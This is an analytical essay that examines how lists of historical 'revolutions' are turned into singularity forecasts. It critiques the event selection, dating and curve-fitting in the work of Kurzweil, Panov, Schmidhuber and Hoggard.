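# Forecasting from lists of historical revolutions: accelerating change and the choice of events

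## How a list of revolutions becomes a forecast

Writers on the long history of technology often reduce it to a short list of major steps, such as language, farming, writing and printing. On most of these lists, the gaps between steps shrink from tens of thousands of years to decades as the list nears the present. Some writers have treated this pattern as a law. They measure how fast the gaps shrink and extrapolate to a date when the gaps would vanish, often around the middle of the twenty-first century. Many connect that date with a technological singularity, a predicted period of extremely rapid, machine-driven change.

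The argument conflates the claim that change has sped up with the claim that we can use a list of past events to predict when the next one will happen. Change could have sped up enormously without following a pattern regular enough to predict the year of any future event.

Six events are enough to show the method. Each is a milestone, meaning an event that a list-maker counts as a major step in the history of life or human capability. The time from one milestone to the next is an interval, and the interval ratio is how many times longer one interval is than the one after it. With a plausible set of baseline dates, the list looks like this:

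| Milestone | Baseline date | Years to the next milestone | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100,000 BCE | 90,000 | about 13 |
| Agriculture | 10,000 BCE | 6,800 | about 1.5 |
| Writing | 3200 BCE | 4,650 | about 10 |
| Printing | 1450 | 463 | about 14 |
| Mass production | 1913 | 32 | |
| Computing | 1945 | | |

Every interval is shorter than the one before it, and the 90,000 years before agriculture are about 2,800 times as long as the 32 years before computing. But the intervals shrink unevenly. The gap between agriculture and writing is only one and a half times as long as the gap between writing and printing, while the other ratios between successive intervals are all ten or more.

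To turn this table into a forecast, the forecaster chooses the events, dates them, measures the intervals between them, assumes a rule by which the intervals shrink, and projects that rule past the last event. Every step except measuring the intervals requires judgment.

### Choosing and dating the events

List-makers use different criteria for including events. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Post-Gutenberg Galaxy* (1991), counted three revolutions in the history of human thought (language, writing and print) and saw a fourth coming in scholarly exchange over computer networks. His test was whether a medium changed how people think. Elsewhere he excluded the typewriter, the photocopier and the telephone by that test, and conceded that a purist might call print a refinement of writing.

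In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists six transitions in how people organise information: to language, to writing and mathematical notation, to printing, to the scientific method, to mass production, and to ubiquitous global communication. He modelled his list on one by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose eight transitions in the organisation of life end with language, and he joined the two into a single sequence four billion years long. He deliberately left out iron, steam power, electricity and agriculture, though most people would put agriculture near the top of any list of human revolutions.

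The wording of an entry can matter as much as its presence. The book lists mass production, while the version on Kelly's website, The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology*, lists "industrial production". A historian might date industrial production to the eighteenth century and mass production to Henry Ford's moving assembly line of 1913, so the choice of wording would move a forecaster's milestone by more than a century. It made no difference to Kelly, because he attached no dates to the list and computed nothing from it.

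Language is the hardest of the six to date, and the baseline figure falls within a tenfold range of estimates. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, pooled fifteen genetic studies of when the earliest human populations split. All the descendants of that split have language, so they reason that the capacity for it must be at least as old as the split, about 135,000 years. They date the spread of recognisably modern behaviour, which they think language set off, to around 100,000 years ago. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neandertals also had something like modern speech, which would put the date at about half a million years ago. Kelly chose 50,000 years ago, according to a review in American Scientist.

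Later milestones have firmer dates but still leave room for choice. The historian Robert Darnton wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2008 that Chinese printers had movable type around 1045 and Korean printers had metal characters around 1230. Dating movable type to 1450 means choosing the version that spread.

Darnton also measured the intervals in his own list: 4,300 years from writing to the codex (the book with pages), 1,150 from the codex to movable type, 524 from movable type to the internet, 19 from the internet to search engines, and 7 from search engines to Google's ranking algorithm. He then said that lining up the facts this way had led to "an excessively dramatic conclusion", and that a historian could rearrange the same evidence to emphasize continuity.

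### Three kinds of growth

To project the intervals between milestones, a forecaster needs a rule for how they change. The forecaster also has to assume that every milestone on the list matters equally, so that only the spacing carries information. Without this equal-importance assumption, a short interval might just mean that the list-maker had started to include smaller events.

Authors usually state the rule in terms of the milestone rate, which is one divided by the interval between milestones, or milestones per year. A rising rate can follow very different curves.

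Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. It gets very large but never becomes infinite. Hyperbolic growth has the form C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, t is the current date and t* is a fixed date in the future. As t approaches t*, the divisor approaches zero and the value grows without limit. The date t* is called the singularity date. It is a property of the fitted curve and doesn't by itself show that anything will happen in the world that year. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

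Here are three quantities that all start at 1:

| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, 80/(80 − t) | Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 39 |
| 70 | 128 | 8 | 56 |
| 79 | 239 | 80 | 71 |
| 80 | 256 | infinite | 72 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The hyperbola stays below the exponential for more than 79 years and overtakes it in the last few months. The hyperbola first doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, while the exponential doubles every 10 years. The logistic curve nearly doubles in its first decade, grows the most between years 60 and 70, and then grows less and less, so a graph of its growth rate over time is bell-shaped.

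A logistic curve and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart in their early years, but the forecast depends on which one is used. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Theodore Modis, a physicist who has worked on milestone lists for two decades, fitted both curves to the same 27 milestones and got different dates for the milestones still to come.

Since the intervals on a list can run from 90,000 years down to 32, an ordinary graph squashes everything recent into one corner. Forecasters therefore like the log-log plot, on which each step along either axis multiplies the value, say by ten, instead of adding to it. Ray Kurzweil's chart of fifteen lists uses this format. A power law, in which multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a matching factor, appears on it as a straight line. The hyperbola in the table is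 a power law. Its value is 2 with 40 years left, 4 with 20 left and 8 with 10 left, doubling each time the time left halves. An exponential plotted against the time left bends and flattens, because the step from 100 years to 10 covers 90 years of growth and the step from 10 to 1 covers only nine.

The same format makes errors hard to see. Doubling an interval moves its point by less than a third of a tenfold step, which is a small shift on a chart that spans several of these steps.

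### The three-date rule

The simplest rule of shrinkage is a fixed interval ratio. If it holds exactly, three dates are enough to find the end of the series. Call the last two intervals d1 and then d2. The series ends at

t* = last date + d2²/(d1 − d2)

If events occur in years 0, 400 and 600, the intervals are 400 and 200 years, so t* = 600 + 40,000/200 = 800. Each later interval is half the one before, so the series continues with events in 700, 750, 775 and so on, and infinitely many events fall before year 800. The fraction in the formula is the sum of those remaining intervals.

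A fixed ratio also makes the milestone rate hyperbolic. In this example, 800 years remain in year 0 and the next interval is 400 years; in year 400, 400 years remain and the next interval is 200. The interval is always half the time left, so the rate in year t is 2/(800 − t) milestones per year. A forecast needs this yearly rate, which grows faster than any exponential. Some writers call such a list "exponential" because the intervals shrink by a constant factor per milestone.

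The astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a forecast with this structure in 1983. He listed "mindsteps" in the human view of the cosmos and dated the coming ones to 2021, 2045 and 2051, with the series ending in 2053. His last two intervals are 24 and 6 years, so the rule gives 2051 + 6²/(24 − 6) = 2053.

The rule fails when d2 is not shorter than d1. If the intervals are equal, the divisor is zero and there is no end date. If the intervals are growing, the formula returns a date before the last event. For example, events in years 0, 200 and 600 give the year −200.

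The three-date rule also fails, less obviously, when the intervals shrink in a different pattern. Suppose they run 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 years, each being 100 divided by its place in the series. These intervals keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, so the list never ends, and its milestone rate grows roughly exponentially. The three-date rule, applied to the first three events (years 0, 100 and 150), predicts an end in year 200, but the fifth event arrives in 208. Intervals produce a singularity date only if they shrink fast enough, and we cannot tell from three dates whether they will continue to do so.

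Physicists use the same mathematics to study physical systems. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* (Sornette, 1998), a review that includes the failure of materials under stress, gives an algebraically identical formula. It also describes how Chaline and colleagues fitted shrinking intervals to major events in the fossil record and got end dates of roughly the present for North American horses and about two million years from now for primates. The statistical significance was very high, but Sornette worried that the events might not have been dated independently of the mathematical analysis, which would make the significance meaningless. This concern applies at least as strongly to a list of human revolutions, where the author often picks the events as well as the dates.

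The last three of the six baseline milestones (printing, mass production and computing) give a date of 1945 + 32²/431, or 1947. Agriculture, writing and printing give a date around the year 11,500. Neither is a serious forecast, and the gap between them comes from the uneven ratios in the first table, even with the events and dates unchanged. Forecasters therefore tend to fit a curve through a whole list, which averages over the unevenness but does not remove it.

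### The word "singularity" and three readings of the pattern

The idea that accelerating history might reach a limit has a famous source in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's memorial essay for his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He described the idea in one sentence, without a list of revolutions, any dates or a curve, and did not record who said what.

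The essay shows how von Neumann thought about the future. He knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, and Ulam compared his forecasting to "analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right. After the war, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. His own published worry about acceleration was more concrete. In *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 Fortune article, he argued that the industrial revolution was running out of room on Earth.

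Later authors added to the meaning of "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds three elements in careful accounts of a technological singularity: acceleration, a discontinuity in human history, and superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human level. Lists of milestones are one of several ways to measure the acceleration. They have no direct bearing on superintelligence, and they yield a discontinuity only if the curve through them is a hyperbola or steeper.

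Researchers interpret the shrinking intervals in three ways. The first is that the intervals will keep shrinking until the sequence ends near our own time, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put at around 2040 in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007). Modis and others accept that change accelerated but think it follows a logistic curve, so milestones will soon start to arrive further apart. The third interpretation, which Schmidhuber raised against his own pattern, is that the intervals shrink because people remember and record the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

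## Kurzweil's argument from fifteen lists of events

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and speech recognition, is the best-known advocate of a technological singularity in the 2040s. In his 2005 book, he uses charts of shrinking intervals between events to argue that change has sped up. He gets his date for the singularity, 2045, from trends in computing rather than from the charts.

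### Why each stage should come faster

Kurzweil uses positive feedback to explain why the next interval should be short, since a list of dates alone gives no reason to expect this. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which make the next stage quicker to reach. For example, he notes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many of the details of the next generation.

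Kurzweil thinks biology worked the same way. DNA recorded successful designs, and once the basic animal body plans existed, organs such as the brain could develop quickly. Eventually evolution produced a species that could reason abstractly and grip tools, and technology took over as the faster process. He uses this continuity to justify putting the first cells and the personal computer on one chart.

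Growth usually runs into limits. The standard example is rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run out. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, which he expects to follow a logistic curve. Manufacturers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. Kurzweil argues that as a technology nears its limit, more research money goes to its successor, so a series of logistic curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He expects intelligent machines to take over invention when people can no longer keep up.

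Kurzweil estimates that the milestone rate, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles about every ten years. If it doubled every ten years from 2000 onwards, the twenty-first century would contain almost 15,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil's own figure is about 20,000, and he also thinks the doubling is getting faster. The ten-year doubling curve has no special point at 2045. The pace would be about 23 times that of 2000 in that year and about 24 times a year later.

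The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turns the feedback into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Together these give

dW/dt = cW

where dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows and c is a constant. The solution is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is what Kurzweil calls a double exponential. It climbs extremely fast but stays finite at every date.

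With slightly stronger feedback, knowledge (W) becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if dW/dt is proportional to W², so that doubling knowledge makes it grow four times as fast. Kurzweil works through this case and rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. So the feedback is a good reason to expect acceleration, but it leaves open whether the curve has a singularity date.

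### What the charts plot

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, prints four charts of milestones on consecutive pages. The first plots about twenty events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and he describes this selection as his own view of the key developments. The horizontal axis shows time before the present, the vertical axis shows "time to next event", and both are logarithmic.

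With the baseline dates used earlier, printing would be plotted at 555 years before 2005 with a height of 463 years, and mass production at 92 years with a height of 32. Kurzweil's own intervals range from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. His points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and he takes this as evidence of continual acceleration.

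The last event on a list has no point on the chart, because nothing has followed it yet. The Web only marks the end of the personal computer's interval, which is why the chart stops around the mid-1970s. The interval between an event and its successor also can't be longer than the time since the event. If an event happened 555 years ago, for example, its successor can't have come 600 years later. The highest possible position for a point therefore falls steadily towards the present, whichever events the author picks.

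The second chart shows the same data with an ordinary time axis. The third combines fifteen lists of events. The fourth shows the canonical milestones, which Modis made by merging clusters of events from those lists.

In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil (2005) recalled people saying that he had plotted only points that fitted his straight line. In response, he combined other people's lists, including those of Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He said the people who compiled them were "not trying to make my point or disprove it". The lists differ in their dates and in which events they include, so the combined chart has a thick band of points where the first had a thin line, but the slope is the same.

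The fifteen lists are a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil himself cherry-picked events to suit his theory, because people who had never heard of the theory produced similar lists.

### How independent the lists are

The other twelve lists come from an astronomy education project at the University of Arizona, the biochemist Paul Boyer, the cosmologists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, the astronomer Jean Heidmann, a symposium on the history of life, the anthropologist Phillip Tobias, David Nelson's lectures on molecular evolution, two books on human origins, Richard Coren's book on evolution and information, and Modis, who is the source of two. Modis collected thirteen of the fifteen lists for his own research. Those thirteen contain 203 events, or about sixteen each.

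The notes to Kurzweil's book show how much these sources overlap. Modis supplied the exact dates for the Sagan, museum and Boyer lists. Two more lists are under his own name, so he provided the dates for five of the fifteen. This matters a great deal because the chart plots only dates and the gaps between them. Tobias's list is a chapter in the published volume of the symposium, and that volume is also counted as a separate list. Kurzweil also doesn't explain how the two Modis lists differ. If either is the merged set, the chart plots many of the other lists' events a second time.

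Even lists with no author in common draw on the same standard history. An encyclopaedia, a museum and a university lecturer will all include the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, the mammals and the first humans, because textbooks divide history at these points. The lists therefore agree partly because they share sources. Pooling them averages out individual authors' quirks but can't remove a bias that all the authors share.

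Kurzweil's own chart has a bias of this kind. Seven of its entries are mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. These are successively narrower groups in the classification of humans, so each is necessarily younger than the one before it. A similar list for the domestic cat would also tend to bunch up towards the present, but few people would take that as evidence that evolution had been accelerating.

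The most recent part of the combined chart matters most for forecasting, but it depends on far fewer than fifteen opinions. Most of the sources are about the universe, the history of life or human origins. Three deal only with human evolution and its immediate background, and one of these, a book edited by Göran Burenhult, stops at 10,000 BC, before writing, printing or computers.

So the pooled chart shows that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern. But it should not count as fifteen separate confirmations, and it provides little information about the last few centuries.

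### Kevin Drum extends the line

The political blogger Kevin Drum noticed a more basic problem with a chart in Kurzweil's book, which stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Drum thought this was cheating, though he wrote in *The Singularity*, a September 2005 post for Washington Monthly, that he already agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines and found the trends in hardware and software pretty much indisputable. He scanned the chart, extended it to the month before his post, and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

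They weren't. On this reading, the singularity should have been imminent, but Kurzweil predicted it was forty years away.

Drum's reading of the chart was fair. The personal computer's interval is fourteen years, about half of the thirty years between it and the book. If intervals stay at about half the time before the present, an event from one month ago should be followed by another within about two weeks. Drum got one week by extending the line on a scanned page, which is close enough given how imprecise that method is.

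Kurzweil replied by email, and Drum added the reply to his post. "It isn't valid to extend a log-log plot," Kurzweil wrote. Such a plot shows only that something has accelerated in the past. To project a trend, one should plot it with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and also show that it won't level off. He said this was why he had studied the physical limits of computing at such length. He added that exponential and double exponential trends eventually reach "fantastic levels" but never a mathematical singularity.

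A logarithmic axis of years before the present can't show the future. Equal steps to the right go from 100 years ago to 10, then to 1, then to about five weeks, and never reach today. A line like Kurzweil's therefore approaches an interval of zero in whatever year someone draws the chart. It pointed to 2005 in 2005, and if someone redrew it in 2026 it would point to 2026, even though the personal computer would now be about fifty years back with the same fourteen-year interval. The chart can't give a date for the singularity, because the person who draws it has already fixed the end point.

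But Drum had extended the line over thirty years that had already passed, not into the future. He asked why the inventions had not arrived on schedule, and Kurzweil's reply doesn't answer that question.

The best defence of the chart is that the intervals might be shrinking towards zero in 2045 instead of 2005, with each about half the time left until then. The interval in 2005 would then be about twenty years, so the chart would not imply weekly revolutions. But this curve is a hyperbola, a type Kurzweil had rejected in his own appendix, so he could not use this defence.

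The second chart in Kurzweil's book already uses the format he told Drum one could validly extend, with an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. But the milestones on it do not follow the exponential curve he wants to project. Exponential growth in the milestone rate would appear there as a sloping straight line. His points instead drop almost vertically at the right-hand edge, and the Russian scholar Korotayev (2018) later identified the curve as hyperbolic in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*.

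He also referred Drum to another chart, which shows how long communication technologies took to reach mass use. Kurzweil (2006) gives the end points as half a century for the telephone to reach a quarter of the US population and seven years for the Web. This is evidence that new products now spread faster, but it doesn't measure how often major inventions appear. It also shows a slower acceleration than he claims for milestones. Going from fifty years to seven takes fewer than three halvings, and the telephone and the Web are about 115 years apart, so adoption times halved roughly every forty years on average, whereas Kurzweil had said that paradigm-shift times were halving every ten years.

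By Kurzweil's own account in this exchange, the lists are evidence only of past acceleration. Within weeks of the book's publication, he called it invalid to use his charts to predict a year.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil gets the date by comparing computers with brains, as the research group AI Impacts explains in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expects that by the mid-2040s, the computing capacity built in a single year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He considers the early 2030s too soon because intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly enough.

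The figures in Kurzweil's appendix allow a rough reconstruction that uses no list of milestones. He puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and the human race at ten billion brains, which makes 10²⁶. A billion times as much is 10³⁵. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, roughly his estimate for 2005, every $1,000 has to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second to reach that total. The formula he fitted to the prices of twentieth-century machines reaches this level around 2049. Higher spending would bring the date forward, so the mid-2040s is a reasonable reading of his assumptions.

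The factor of a billion reflects Kurzweil's judgement of how much computing would transform human life. With the same formula and spending, a factor of a million gives about 2042 and a factor of a trillion gives about 2055. If the threshold is merely to match all human brains, the date is about 2026. Changing the threshold a thousandfold moves the date by only six or seven years, which is a strength of the argument. It also means that Kurzweil chose 2045 from a smooth curve that has no special feature at that date.

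He has much better data for this curve than for the milestones. In his 2001 essay he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years to one. He compares this regularity to the behaviour of a gas, in which each molecule moves unpredictably but the whole follows precise laws. The comparison is plausible for computer prices, which reflect the decisions of millions of engineers and buyers, but much less so for 28 canonical milestones. Even for computing, better hardware alone is not enough to transform society, and AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil seems to agree elsewhere that software must improve substantially too.

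Kurzweil kept the date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He attributes it to "long-term trends", the most important of which, he says, is the amount of computing a dollar can buy. He also repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he doesn't expect rates of change to become infinite.

Kurzweil's old formula implies that the amount of computing a dollar buys, after inflation, would increase about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In the new book, he reports an increase of about 11,200 times. This is about twenty times smaller than predicted and puts progress roughly four years behind the formula, though Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule".

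The introduction and first chapter contain no chart of event lists. They keep Kurzweil's older scheme of six epochs, which runs from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a merger of humans with machines and the spread of intelligence through the universe. To show the acceleration, he now compares evolution, which added about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, with the computing power that a given sum can buy, which doubles about every sixteen months.

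## The claim that intervals shrink by a fixed ratio

Kurzweil's charts show intervals shrinking towards the present, but he never calculated an interval ratio from them. Other writers have looked for a single ratio that holds across history, and their answers include 2, 2.67 and 4.669. A fixed ratio would matter for forecasting because it always produces a singularity date. If the same ratio kept appearing in independently made lists, it would also suggest a law behind the events.

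### Estimating the ratio from the dates

In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005), a physicist at Moscow State University, listed 19 "biospheric revolutions". He counts civilisation as the latest stage of the biosphere, so his list runs continuously from the first cells to the service economy. A Russian version, which Korotayev reproduces, adds a twentieth event, dated 1991. The interval ratios below use the midpoint wherever Panov gives a range of dates.

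| Milestone | Date | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.7 |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 2.8 |
| Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | 2.0 |
| Rise of reptiles | 235 million years ago | 4.0 |
| Rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 2.2 |
| Spread of apes | 24 million years ago | 7.1 |
| First members of the human family | 4–5 million years ago | 2.6 |
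| First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 3.5 |
| Fire | 700,000 years ago | 1.1 |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 3.2 |
| Neanderthal culture | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 2.9 |
| Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 years ago | 5.9 |
| Agriculture | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 1.8 |
| Cities and writing | 4000–3000 BCE | 2.2 |
| Iron Age empires, new philosophies and religions | 750 BCE | 1.3 |
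| Start of the Middle Ages | 500 | 3.0 |
| Printing and early manufacturing | 1500 | 2.8 |
| Steam and electricity | 1830 | 2.9 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | |

Panov assumed that the time left before the singularity date shrinks by the same factor, a, at each milestone:

t_n = t* − T/aⁿ

Here t_n is the date of milestone number n, and T is the length of the whole process, about four billion years. If the time left shrinks by a constant factor, so do the intervals, which makes a the interval ratio. Taking logarithms gives

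log(t* − t_n) = log T − n log a

This is a straight line. Each milestone should sit one equal step below the last, and the size of the step gives a.

The line also gives the end date, t*, because a wrong value bends the line's lower end. If t* were 1960, the milestones of 1500, 1830 and 1950 would lie 460, 130 and 10 years before it, and the last step would be a factor of 13. If t* were 2100, they would lie 600, 270 and 150 years before it, with steps of only 2.2 and 1.8. If t* is 2004, the steps are 2.9 and 3.2, much closer to the ratios in the rest of the list. The early milestones hardly affect this choice, because moving t* by 15 years changes the distance to agriculture by only about 0.14 per cent.

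The best fit gave a ratio of 2.67 ± 0.15 and an end date of 2004 ± 15 years. The central date had passed when the paper came out, and the range ended in 2019, though Korotayev later refit the list and got 2027. Panov concluded that a four-billion-year pattern of evolution was close to its end, but he did not predict an explosion in 2004. He warned that his formula was only a description and could not support serious predictions about the far future.

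The ratio of 2.67 is an average of steps that range from 1.1 to 7.1. When the steps are measured by the time left until 2004, their average also falls, from 3.1 between the origin of life and the first members of the human family, to 2.7 from there to agriculture, and 2.4 from agriculture to 1950. The fall may be chance, since the steps are so uneven, but the list doesn't show a constant ratio over four billion years.

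Panov admits there is "no exact method" for selecting the revolutions. He also says each date could move by up to 30 per cent of its distance from the present without harming the analysis. Shifts of that size are enough to put standardised stone tools before fire.

Panov says that his result confirms two earlier estimates with greater precision. The economist Graeme Snooks had proposed a ratio of 3, and the physicist Sergei Kapitza had proposed 2.5 to 3 for human evolution. But Panov took his periods of human history from Kapitza and the historian Igor Diakonov, who had written that history was accelerating towards a singularity. Panov cites Diakonov for all seven milestones from agriculture to 1950, so the agreement for that part of the list comes partly from his choice of sources.

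### Choosing a ratio and finding events to match

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) starts with the history of computing and takes Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623 as the first event. Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer followed about two centuries later, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse about a century after that, and the World Wide Web another half-century later, in 1990. If the intervals kept halving, the next radical change would come by 2015, and the series would end between 2030 and 2040.

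The pattern depends on treating everything between about 1941 and 1990 as predictable, incremental progress, including the transistor, which Modis counts as part of a milestone. Adding the transistor, from 1947, would put an interval of roughly ten years before one of 43 years, and the intervals would no longer be shrinking.

Schmidhuber then extended the idea to the whole of human history. He set the end at 2040 and counted back one lifetime of 80 years, then two, four, eight and so on up to 512. These are his slots as calendar dates, with some of the events he puts in each:

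| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,920 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,440 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3080 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, the Old Testament, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science and culture |
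| 8 | 1400 | A vast Asian empire, guns, ocean exploration, printing in Europe, the Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines, first flying machines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory, the height of European colonialism |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, the structure of DNA, pop culture |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |
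| 1/4 | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

The ratio is exactly 2 because Schmidhuber chose it. The only open question is whether important events fall near the slots, and he accepts almost any kind of event, which makes matches easy to find. The slot for 1400 holds an empire, a weapon, an information technology and a religious upheaval. Printing appears twice, once for China and once for Europe, and industrial revolutions appear in three slots.

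Schmidhuber allows an error of not much more than 10 per cent on each date. For the 1400 slot, 10 per cent of 640 years gives a window from 1336 to 1464. Gutenberg's press falls inside this window, but the Reformation came about fifty years after it closed, and the empire, evidently that of the Mongols, was at its largest in the thirteenth century. The Web, which he dates to 1990 in his history of computing, also falls outside its window, which extends only four years either side of 2000.

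Even a strict 10 per cent rule would be easy to satisfy with this many candidates. The windows cover about 29 per cent of the time between one slot and the next on a logarithmic scale, so an event placed at random on that scale would have a 29 per cent chance of landing in one. With six candidates for every slot, the chance that at least one fits is about 87 per cent. We should therefore expect nearly all the slots to be filled even if history followed no pattern.

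Historical events can also be matched to slots with an end date other than 2040. Moving the end to 2100 shifts every slot forward by sixty years, so that the later ones fall at 1460, 1780, 1940 and 2020. The first three suit printing in Europe, steam power and the computer at least as well as the original dates. Schmidhuber, who told readers to take his list with a grain of salt, gives no rule for deciding whether 2015 or 2020 brought the change he expected, so an uneventful year would not have counted against his forecast.

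### Taking the ratio from chaos theory

Hoggard (2024), in *How Chaos Theory Brings Order to the Evolution of Intelligence*, expects a particular ratio because he thinks evolution follows a pattern known from simple mathematical models of population growth.

In the standard model, the logistic map, x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, and next year's population is

r·x·(1 − x)

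where r is the growth rate. (Despite the name, the behaviour here is quite different from a logistic curve.) When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a single level. Just above 3, it overshoots its resources, crashes and recovers, so that it alternates between two levels. At about 3.449 the cycle splits again and takes four years to repeat, at 3.544 it takes eight years, and at 3.564 sixteen. The gaps between these splitting points are 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020. Each is between four and five times as long as the next, and the ratio of successive gaps settles at 4.669. The splits pile up at r ≈ 3.57, called the accumulation point, beyond which the population becomes chaotic.

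The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in the 1970s that the same number appears in every model of this type whose curve has a single smooth hump, whatever the model's other details. Hoggard therefore hopes to apply the constant to cells, apes and scribes alike. Evolution is nonlinear and repeats over generations, and he thinks it has a limited resource, because beneficial changes become harder to find as organisms become more complex. When one way of adapting runs out, a new one takes over, and he treats each takeover as a split.

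Hoggard's milestones are new ways of passing on information. The core of the list comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors and the archaeologist Anders Högberg, who described six methods by which parents deliberately teach their young. Teaching leaves few traces, so he dates most of the methods by skills that he thinks required them.

| Way of passing on information | Evidence used for the date | Predicted years before 2000 | Estimated years before 2000 |
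|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of matter | Big Bang | 26.8 billion | 13.8 billion |
| Copying DNA | Single cells | 5.67 billion | 3.77–4.28 billion |
| Sexual reproduction | Multicellular life | 1.22 billion | 1.17–1.22 billion |
| Parental approval | Parental care | 252 million | 252–259 million |
| Giving a tool to the young | Tool use | 53 million | 40–56 million |
| Drawing attention to an object | Toolmaking | 11 million | 12–16 million |
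| Demonstration | Making tools with tools | 2.57 million | 2.55–2.60 million |
| Communicating concepts | Tools made of several parts | 502,000 | 450,000–550,000 |
| Explaining how concepts relate | Tools for making clothes | 106,000 | 90,000–120,000 |
| Narrating | Domestic dogs | 25,000 | 20,000–26,000 |
| Teaching reading and writing | Coherent written texts | 4,734 | 4,500–4,600 |

The theory failed with only the six teaching methods, because the interval between parental approval and drawing attention was 24.5 times as long as the one after it. Hoggard inferred that a method was missing and added one in the gap, a parent handing a tool to its young. The interval ratios became 5.85, 3.58, 4.72, 5.69 and 4.49, and a curve through the intervals gave an average ratio of 4.735, which is 1.4 per cent above Feigenbaum's constant.

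Hoggard argues that this rules out cherry-picking, because the list came from researchers who had no such ratio in mind. He also had an independent reason to add the event, because biologists reported in 2016 that chimpanzees teach by handing over tools, too late for the original authors to include it. But he went looking for a missing event because the ratio was wrong, and the one he added has no archaeological date. He places it somewhere between the first primates and the last common ancestor of today's tool-using primates, a range of 16 million years. Without that event, the same kind of curve gives a ratio of about 7.

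The theory also influenced Hoggard's choice of fossils. For parental care he had two candidates, a group of mammal-like cynodonts from about 255 million years ago and a pair of reptiles from about 307 million years ago. The reptiles were weaker evidence, since they might only have been sheltering under the same tree. Hoggard could have rejected them for that reason alone, but he wrote that it was admissible to "choose the event that best suits the theory". Using the reptiles' date would have raised the average ratio to about 4.9, so the close match with 4.669 depends on decisions he made with that number in mind.

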